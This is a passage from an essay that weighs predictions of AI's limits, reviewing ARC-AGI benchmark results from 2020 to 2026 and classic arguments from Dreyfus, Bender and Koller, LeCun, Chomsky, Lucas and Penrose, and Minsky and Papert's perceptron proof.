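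This makes scores hard to interpret at a glance. A system could score 7.8% by finishing a few levels efficiently, or by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as people take. But the testers stop a system once it has used five times as many actions as people take, so any level it finishes is worth at least about 4%. A system that scores 0.5% overall must therefore have failed to finish most levels.

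ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," but a typical person would not solve every game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% means that every game can be solved by some people. The human figure for each level is a median among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, on the easier public games, gives a better idea of ordinary human performance.

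### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Most of the later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state which harness was used. The harness matters a lot for version 3, so the table names it where another source gives it.

| Version | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Language models | 0% | |
| 1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% | Program search with hand-written parts |
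| 1 | 2024 | Language models | 5% | |
| 1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | Extra training on each puzzle's examples |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | 75.7% | About $200 per puzzle |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | 87.5% | Much more computing |
| 2 | 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About 3% | |
| 2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| 2 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | |
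| 2 | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Bare interface |
| 3 | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard harness |
| 3 | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not stated, probably Standard |
| 3 | 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter (62.7% with Standard) |
| 3 | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter (70.3% with Standard) |

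Version 1 lasted five years before a model passed 85%, version 2 lasted at most about 15 months, and version 3 lasted a little over five months. The version 3 figure depends on a score achieved with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the record is 81.2%, set by Claude Fable 5.2.

The zero for 2020 applies only to language models, so people who cited such low scores as the limit of "AI" were describing one kind of AI. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations got about 20% on version 1 that year. In a 2025 preview of version 3, a small network that learned which actions changed the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The best general models later scored only 0.5% on the full test.

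The version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers scored lower than the one tested in December 2024. It scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*.

### What the low scores seemed to prove

Chollet's view that scaling alone wouldn't be enough has held up well. In the same comparison, models that answered without extended reasoning were still near the bottom on version 1 in 2025, with Llama 4 Maverick scoring 4.4% and GPT-4.1 Nano 0%. As late as March 2026, the organisers reported that the newest models of this kind did poorly. Scores rose when developers trained models to reason at length before answering.

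This is a problem for the second premise of the inductive argument, which requires successors to be broadly the same kind of system. If a reasoning model is a new kind of system, then the old kind did have a limit, and Chollet identified it years in advance. But knowing the limit did little to help forecast when AI would solve the puzzles, because developers added the missing part.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) then argued for a new limit, that the reasoning of AI systems was "fundamentally constrained" by the knowledge they had picked up in training, whereas human reasoning was not. They thought that reaching the accuracy needed for the version 2 prize was mostly a matter of engineering, but that reaching the required efficiency would take new science. They were right about accuracy, since competitors passed 85% within the year. Their claim about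 knowledge is harder to judge, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models that mastered version 3 were trained on.

ARC Prize's spring 2026 analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on version 3 found three patterns of error. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives examples of each:

- The models noticed what an action did but couldn't fit it into a picture of the whole game. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.
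- They mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combining keys might be Breakout.
- They drew the wrong lesson from success. Opus 4.7 finished one level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game was actually about pushing and matching shapes, but the model took the win as confirmation and got stuck on the next level.

Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 sometimes found the right one but kept considering others.

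This was careful work as a description of two models in one set-up. The Decoder expected critics to cite it as support for the broader view that language models match patterns without understanding and don't build causal models of the world, but later results weakened that case. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the paint game once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves. Around the same time, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 99% on the public games with existing Claude models. The harness had the model write down a game's rules as a program and check them against what had happened so far. The score overstates the models' ability, because the team reran weak games with a stronger model and kept the better result, and because the harness supplied much of the method. But the result is hard to reconcile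 with an inability to form causal models at all.

By September, a model could devise the method itself. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. The notes amounted to a working model of an unfamiliar game, which earlier models had lacked, though one can still argue that this isn't real understanding.

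Commentary on the July score was also soon out of date. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that was refuting mathematical conjectures, and called the model incredible for being both so good and so bad. The contrast was real, but the record reached 30% fifteen days later and nearly 100% within two months.

Before the launch, the organisers expected AI to remain less efficient than people in the number of actions it used, since a model might solve a game but would probably need much more exploration to do it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as people do.

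Astra used experience efficiently, which Chollet's formula rewards, but it was expensive. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. ARC Prize paid its human players around $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest whose winners must publish their code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results announced on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles of version 2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that version went unclaimed.

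The winning programs run offline, so they can't send the puzzles to a large commercial model. Anyone can inspect how they work, which removes some of the secrecy that makes company results hard to interpret. But the contestants built their systems for this test, and by the organisers' own standard, a high score from such a system is weak evidence of general intelligence. It does show how much preparation can achieve, even on hidden games.

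CompressARC, one of the 2025 prize-winners, has only 76,000 parameters and starts untrained on every puzzle, yet it solved 20% of the version 1 evaluation puzzles. Because it starts with so little knowledge and sees so few examples, it might score quite highly on Chollet's formula for what it achieves. But it can only do ARC puzzles, and the formula measures intelligence only over the chosen range of tasks.

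### Novelty, preparation or a narrow test

The most favourable reading of the 2026 scores is that models have become much better at adapting to things they haven't seen. Version 3 provides the strongest evidence for this, because the scored games were hidden and came without instructions, and random play almost never gets past their later levels. Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people needed.

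A sceptic can reply that the models had practised on something similar. A reader on The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because companies saturate these tests by making large collections of similar games. This objection doesn't depend on the result, so it isn't moving the goalposts. Evidence from earlier versions of ARC also gives it some support. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as bare numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours in ARC, but nobody had told it the colours or mentioned ARC. They concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC data, though they couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

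Keeping the test puzzles hidden doesn't fully prevent developers from training for them. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The test puzzles are then no longer very new to the model, even though it has never seen them. Chollet's original paper ruled out using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. His formula would penalize a model heavily for practice on similar games, but hardly at all for irrelevant knowledge such as history. The ARC score makes no deduction for that practice.

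A high score on one version doesn't always carry over to the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored nearly the same on version 2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but got 72.4% and 2.6% on version 3. The harness may explain part of the gap, and version 3 requires exploration that the grid puzzles don't. Still, if a high score on version 2 showed a general ability to handle novelty, one would expect Inkling to have done better on version 3.

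A third possibility is that the tests are too narrow to settle the matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet had asked that an ideal benchmark establish how well its scores predict success at real tasks. ARC Prize argues that the first two versions signalled the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents, but that is a rough match in timing, not a measured relationship. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% on version 3 but produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

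ARC Prize accepts much of this. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, but points out that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the real world. It also said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

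The favourable reading seems mostly right for version 3, if the claim is limited to learning small, rule-governed games. We do not know how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games. The best evidence would be how well today's models do on an unfamiliar kind of task before anyone has had time to prepare. Version 3 was such a test for the models that had done well on version 2, and they scored about 0.5%. However, the bare interface lowered their scores, and the designers had intended the test to be hard for the AI of the time.

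The organisers hope to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is supposed to test for the invention of new ideas. In December 2024 Chollet offered a way to tell when the series should end, saying that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Most people don't find it easy to invent new ideas. If they also find the new tasks hard, a low AI score would show a limitation worth knowing about, but not the gap between people and machines that the earlier versions measured.

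## Predictions of limits from theories of mind and language

Chollet had a reason to expect that his puzzles would defeat bigger models of the same kind. Such a reason is a good objection to the inductive argument, whose third premise is that today's failure resembles the ones that later systems overcame. A theory of what a method lacks can show that the resemblance is superficial. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. The man gets closer with each branch, and a graph of his height would look encouraging, but no tree is tall enough to get him there.

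The usual reply is that people who announce such limits have a terrible record. Gwern, who judged Alexander's image bet, takes roughly this view in the GPT-3 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, complaining that AI researchers "do not learn from any falsified predictions". But people often misquote the famous failed predictions, and some of the claims they cite were never about performance.

### Dreyfus on digital computers

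In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. A few years later the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked Dreyfus to assess its work on AI, which he did in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

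AI programs of the time mostly followed explicit rules that people had written, an approach now called symbolic AI. Dreyfus thought people rely on three abilities that such programs lack: keeping an open-ended range of facts at the edge of their attention, telling what is essential from what isn't, and leaving meanings vague until precision is needed.

His example of the first ability is betting on a horse. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but an allergy to goldenrod or a recent argument between the jockey and the owner could also matter. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, while one that ignored them would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

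Chess illustrates the problem of vagueness. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is possible, and some of these depend in turn on whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program must either stop partway through this circular definition of danger and play crudely, or keep following it and never move.

He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said what digital computers could achieve in each:

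| Area | Some of Dreyfus's examples | His expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes by trial and error | Programmable | Programs do these easily |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, simple logic | Programmable | Programs play both games perfectly |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | "amenable to only a small extent" | Computers beat the best players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016, and now prove major theorems |
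| Non-formal | Riddles, translation in context, recognizing distorted patterns | "totally intractable" | Neural networks on digital computers do all three |

### The Mac Hack game

People who discuss Dreyfus's mistakes usually mention a chess game. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) describes arranging for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, and says that Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves beside Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the remark was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

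He was right about the remark. It comes at the end of a survey of existing programs, and in the rest of the sentence Dreyfus teases Simon by pointing out that the world championship was only two years away. Dreyfus also reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one program in 1960. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, turns this report of one game into the much bigger claim that no program could beat a ten-year-old.

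Elsewhere in the report, Dreyfus did make predictions that covered chess. He wrote that significant developments in the complex formal and non-formal areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that current difficulties suggested "the boundary is near". He allowed that a computer could in principle calculate chess to the end, and that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs would get. So he expected chess programs on digital computers to stay weak, but he never said that a machine couldn't beat him.

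The game is poor evidence against that expectation. Papert wrote that Dreyfus was "very roundly trounced", but Simon called it "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" (weak players), according to the Chess Programming Wiki. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, judges Dreyfus to be a beginner.

Mac Hack's results against other people are more informative. It earned a tournament rating of 1400 in 1967. The Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) describes this as the level of a good high-school player. According to ChessBase, it also beat a player rated 1500 and won a prize in the lowest class at a local tournament. Programs therefore reached amateur level within about two years of the report.

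Papert used this to pose a dilemma for Dreyfus. If Mac Hack wasn't a "significant development", a machine could play decent tournament chess without crossing Dreyfus's boundary, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence weren't deluded. If it was, the method Dreyfus had used to locate the boundary was unreliable.

Papert's other main complaint was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus put checkers and chess in different areas because chess has too many possible moves to search, arguing that in practice this difference of degree became a difference in kind. Papert suggested an average of about 7 legal moves per position in checkers and 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead then means examining 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A computer about 6,200 times as fast would make up the difference. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all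 digital computers from those of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity could do.

Papert also noticed that Dreyfus often treated the method he had in mind as the only one possible. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would need to search an enormous list, as though it had to read a telephone directory from the beginning to find a name. He also complained that a program that ignores some factors will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but people don't meet that standard either, since any bettor can fail to hear about the goldenrod.

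In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, argues that this doesn't undermine Dreyfus's general position, because in practice chess is a finite space that a program can search, unlike medicine or economics. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but Dreyfus had put chess in an area where he expected little progress, so his prediction about chess was wrong.

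### Where Dreyfus was right

Dreyfus's opponents did worse on dates. Mac Hack was nowhere near champion level when Simon's ten years ran out in 1967. In the chess rating system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

The best grandmasters of the time were rated above 2600. For a gap of 1,200 points, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 1/1,001 per game, so a program of Mac Hack's strength would have scored about one point in a thousand games against them. Simon correctly predicted that a computer would become champion, but his date was thirty years too early.

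Other optimistic predictions also failed to come true on time. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved theorems in geometry, suggested in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Brey adds that Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do any human task by 1985, and that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected in 1967 that AI would reach all its important goals within a generation.

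Dreyfus's account of why symbolic AI would struggle was much better than these forecasts. In 2001 Brey could still list four things no program did well: understanding ordinary language, interpreting images, guiding a robot through a messy environment and solving creative problems. The Cyc project, begun in 1984, was in effect an attempt to prove Dreyfus wrong about common sense, though perhaps not intended as one. Its staff set out to write down more than a million facts and rules, such as that people normally wear underwear. The result had some commercial uses, but people stopped expecting it to solve machine translation or the other big problems of language. This is good evidence for a limit because a well-funded team spent years trying to overcome it.

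Computers eventually mastered language through neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. This arguably vindicates Dreyfus's call for a different kind of machine. According to Brey, Dreyfus found neural networks closer to his own view of intelligence but doubted that they would be enough. He thought a network that could generalize as people do might need the complexity of a human brain, a body and something like a human upbringing.

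In 1965, Dreyfus considered whether a digital computer could imitate the brain. He granted that it could in principle but ruled it out in practice, because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. Neural networks also run on digital computers, and with enough training data, a network much cruder than the brain could translate a sentence without those equations. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules wouldn't capture everyday understanding, but he wrongly attributed this problem to digital computers instead of the programs.

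### Meaning from text alone

The best-known recent argument for a limit is about what a system can learn from text. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. For example, the expression "Open the window!" is paired with the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window. The paper defines understanding as working out *i* from *e*.

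Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict text. Such a system's training data contains many expressions (*e*) but none of the communicative intents (*i*) behind them, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to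 make a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with the bear. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten, five and a passage of fiction with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

That prediction was already wrong when the paper appeared at a conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given a few examples, it got every two-digit addition problem right in OpenAI's tests and about 80% of three-digit ones. Memorization could explain a correct answer to 3 + 5, but it probably doesn't explain the three-digit results, because OpenAI searched the training data for those problems and found fewer than 1% of them.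 *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that at some point learning to add becomes the simplest way for a network to predict the sums on the internet, because there are far too many to store.

Bender and Koller had already offered a possible defense of their position when they discussed a similar example about computer code. They argued that a model that had seen only the text of programs could not work out what a program would output. Colleagues objected that public code includes tests stating which output should follow from which input. Bender and Koller accepted this, but replied that a learner able to interpret such tests has some access to meaning as well as form.

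One can treat the sums in a textbook the same way. But if worked examples in text count as access to meaning, then no model trained on the internet has learned from form alone, and the theory doesn't apply to any real language model. If they don't count, the prediction about "any pure LM" was false.

The bear is a worse test because the right advice depends on the species. Guides usually say to play dead when a grizzly attacks and to fight back against a black bear. Today's chatbots can give this advice, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who explicitly excluded systems with other kinds of training from their argument. Developers also train chatbots on human feedback and often on images. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, goes beyond the original claim by taking the octopus to stand for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, as many readers do.

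### What a passed test leaves untouched

Bender and Koller made two claims that are easily confused. The first is a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". The second is that such a system doesn't understand language, which may be true however it behaves. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition of understanding already makes the second claim true of any system that deals only with forms.

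Some translation models learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without being told which sentences match. Bender and Koller admitted that if these models became as accurate as models that learn from matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their theory. But they said it might then follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This position is consistent and perhaps correct. If so, the theory doesn't limit how accurately a model can translate, and someone deciding whether to hire a translator can ignore it.

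John Searle's Chinese room, an older thought experiment that Bender and Koller cite, separates understanding from performance. A person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that there is still no understanding. Because he assumes perfect performance from the start, no test result could count against his argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail.

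Researchers have also blurred this distinction. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes papers that cite Bender and Koller as if they had found a fault in particular models. One such paper proposed a new training technique as the remedy, although the improved model would still learn from form alone. The argument about understanding continues. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) claims that tasks resembling invented languages provide evidence that models do use meaning. Such evidence is relevant to how models work, but it can't settle a disagreement over the definition of meaning.

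### Things nobody writes down

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar argument with a concrete example in a podcast interview in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun thought that no text explained this because it is too obvious to mention, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

Within about a year people were posting correct answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models can't have learned them from the interview, because the main training data for both ended in 2021. LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone writes this fact down, but people write a great deal about trays, carts and luggage on trains, and a model can apparently infer the general rule from such sentences. He had shown at most that the fact was missing from text, but his argument required that it be impossible to infer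 from text.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist who studies language, expressed broader doubts in a 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. He considered "general intelligence" an ill-defined goal and was sceptical that scaling up models like GPT-3 would reach it. No test score could refute the claim that the goal is ill-defined. His doubt about scaling is hard to judge because developers also trained models to reason at length and use tools.

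Pinker made a claim that was easier to check in an interview the following February. ChatGPT had been told that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., and asked whether she was alive at noon. It replied that there wasn't enough information. Pinker attributed the error to its training text, which he said never stated explicitly that people live for continuous stretches of time. Later models answer the question correctly, so his explanation didn't identify a lasting limit.

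LeCun's wider theory, that machines need to learn about the physical world from something richer than text, could still be right for robots. Knowing that a cup moves with the table is different from being able to push the table without spilling the coffee. His separate argument that errors accumulate as a model writes is mathematical and doesn't depend on this example.

### Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull

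In a March 2023 *New York Times* essay on ChatGPT, the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, argued that people are born with a kind of grammar that restricts which languages they can learn. In their view, programs like ChatGPT have no such restriction, so they can only summarize patterns and can't explain why a sentence means what it does.

They illustrated this with the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that John is too stubborn for other people to talk to him. A program might instead reason by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". Since "John ate" means that John ate something or other, the program might conclude that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other. They wrote only that programs "may well" make this mistake. Readers soon tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which takes about a minute, and reported that it gave the right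 meaning, so the example failed even in this cautious form.

The claim about possible and impossible languages is a better test of the theory, but it remains disputed. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on English and on altered versions of it that no human community could be expected to speak. Some versions shuffled the words, and another placed a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which would not be expected if they treated all languages alike. A later study with more languages found that in most cases the same type of model learned possible and impossible languages about equally well, which favours Chomsky.

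Chomsky and his co-authors could also accept that ChatGPT reads the sentence about John correctly and deny that this matters, because they wanted an explanation of human language, and a program can give correct answers without providing one. Linguists can reasonably want such an explanation, but a program's failure to provide one is little help in predicting which tasks the next model will fail.

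### Whether the failures are a fair sample

The cases look less one-sided when sorted by how much each prediction covered:

| What the claim covered | Predicted limit | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with hand-written rules | They won't capture everyday common sense (Dreyfus) | Has held |
| Models that answer without extended reasoning | Making them bigger won't solve ARC puzzles (Chollet) | Has mostly held |
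| Any model trained only to predict text | It can't complete "Three plus five equals" (Bender and Koller) | Failed |
| Any model trained on text | It can't learn that objects move with a table (LeCun) | Failed |
| Any digital computer | It will make little progress at chess and none at ordinary language (Dreyfus) | Failed |

Predictions held when they were limited to a particular method and failed when they extended to everything that might replace it. Dreyfus and LeCun each saw that one method wouldn't work, then assumed that no other would. Bender and Koller made a similar mistake. They wrote that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, but it could also generalize from the pairs it had seen.

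Five rows are far too few to establish a rule, and the cases people remember are not a representative sample. A prediction that machines will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but can never be proved right. Suppose theorists make 100 such predictions, of which 70 are true, and after twenty years machines have done 20 of the 30 things they were wrongly said to be incapable of. A list of settled predictions will then have 20 entries, all of them failures, even though the theorists were right 70% of the time.

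Fame can also bias the sample towards predictions that turned out to be right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* presents a paper by Armstrong and two colleagues that treats Dreyfus as a partial success. A reader objected that they had probably included Dreyfus because he turned out to be somewhat right. One reply was that the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped for a significant advance in a single summer, was equally famous and very wrong.

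A fair sample would select predictions by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. One could take every paper at a language conference in 2015 or 2020 that said some method could not do something. One group would write down the exact claim, the kind of system it covered and what would refute it, and another group would look up the results. Predictions not yet refuted would stay in the count, as unpassed tests do in the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Optimistic forecasts from the same papers should go through the same process.

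Some predictions would be hard to mark right or wrong. In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti gave GPT-3 three tests, of mathematics, meaning and ethics. They concluded that seeing it as the beginning of a general form of AI was "uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation* objects that the mathematics test targeted a known weakness in calculation. The conclusion looks much worse now that GPT-3's successors prove theorems and write software, but judges could still disagree about whether GPT-3 was the beginning of general AI.

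Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched for AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, but only 95 gave a date for the development of AI, and the collection was mainly useful for judging when people expected AI to arrive. Without a similar collection of claims about AI's limits, nobody can say what share of those claims fail. The famous failures justify some suspicion when someone concludes that a fact or skill can't be learned just because they see no way to learn it. They are a weaker reason to dismiss someone who names a specific method, explains what it lacks and can point to years of serious attempts that failed for that reason.

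## Mathematical arguments for limits

Dreyfus and LeCun gave reasons for the limits they predicted, but no proofs. A proof would be much stronger evidence of a limit than a failed test. A system that fails a test many times may still occasionally succeed, and the next model may do better. A theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, and more data or computing power can't overcome the limit it proves.

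A theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that a compass and an unmarked ruler can't divide every angle into exactly three equal parts. With two marks on the ruler, it can be done easily using a method that goes back to Archimedes. Even without the marks, one can get as close as one likes by repeated halving, since 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and an approximation is good enough for practical work like carpentry. The assumptions in mathematical arguments about AI need the same scrutiny, because most of the disagreement is about whether they describe the systems people build.

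### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The oldest of these arguments is about all machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions. Whatever it can produce as true therefore corresponds to the theorems of some formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them.
2. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic contains a formula it can't prove. In effect, the formula reads "This formula is unprovable in the system".
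3. A person can see that this formula is true. If the system could prove it, the formula would be false, and a consistent system would have contradicted itself. So the system can't prove it, which is what the formula claims.
4. For every machine, then, there is a truth that a person can see and the machine can't produce. No machine is a complete model of the mind.

Turing answered a version of the mathematical argument in 1950. He granted that for any machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. But he pointed out that nobody had proved people are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He also noted that another machine might correctly answer a question that one machine fails. In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) added that mathematicians probably can't avoid making mistakes if they are sometimes to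 find new methods, and he expected intelligent machines to make mistakes too.

Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, and that even a trivial difference shows they are not. Someone who claims the mind is a machine names a particular machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel formula. Adding that formula to the machine's axioms, or adding a routine that endlessly produces such formulas, creates a different machine with a new Gödel formula.

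The weak point is the third premise. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel formula, so a person can be sure the formula is true only if they know the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they may be unable to establish their own consistency, and then they can't see that their own formula is true. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. That seems a fair description of people, but a machine could also withdraw statements that turn out to conflict.

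The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects other objections. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the system behind a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could write down its formula. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, so humans, like machines, can be unable to assert a truth that others can see.

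The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that formula, and I am supposed to be F′. This contradiction implies that no formal system captures my reasoning.

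The philosopher David Chalmers thought the most vulnerable step was the claim that I know I am sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose distinguished such correctable mistakes from truths that mathematicians find "unassailable", but McDermott considered this too vague. Gödel concluded only that either the mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve.

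Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would be no use for forecasting, because it gives no reason to expect AI to fail at law, chess or the next benchmark. He accepted that people would one day build machines to reproduce any particular kind of mind-like behaviour, and to outdo people at many kinds. He denied only that a single machine could reproduce them all.

### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

The next theorem is about a much smaller class of machines, and it is correct. A perceptron, a device developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the 1950s, decides by adding up evidence. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, describe it as a set of simple features φ₁, φ₂, … of a picture X, each with a weight α. The perceptron answers "yes" exactly when

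α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ,

where θ is a threshold. Training consists of adjusting the weights and the threshold.

A network of this kind that looks at its inputs one at a time can't compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the inputs have weights *a* and *b*, four conditions must hold:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give "no", so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give "yes", so *a* > θ.
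- Inputs 0 and 1 give "yes", so *b* > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give "no", so *a* + *b* ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *a* + *b* > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work and no amount of training will help.

Minsky and Papert used nearly the same algebra to show that a perceptron whose features each cover only a small region of a picture can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece. They took a long figure in two separate parts. Changing either its left end or its right end connects the parts, but changing both leaves them separate. No feature covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total add up. If each change alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

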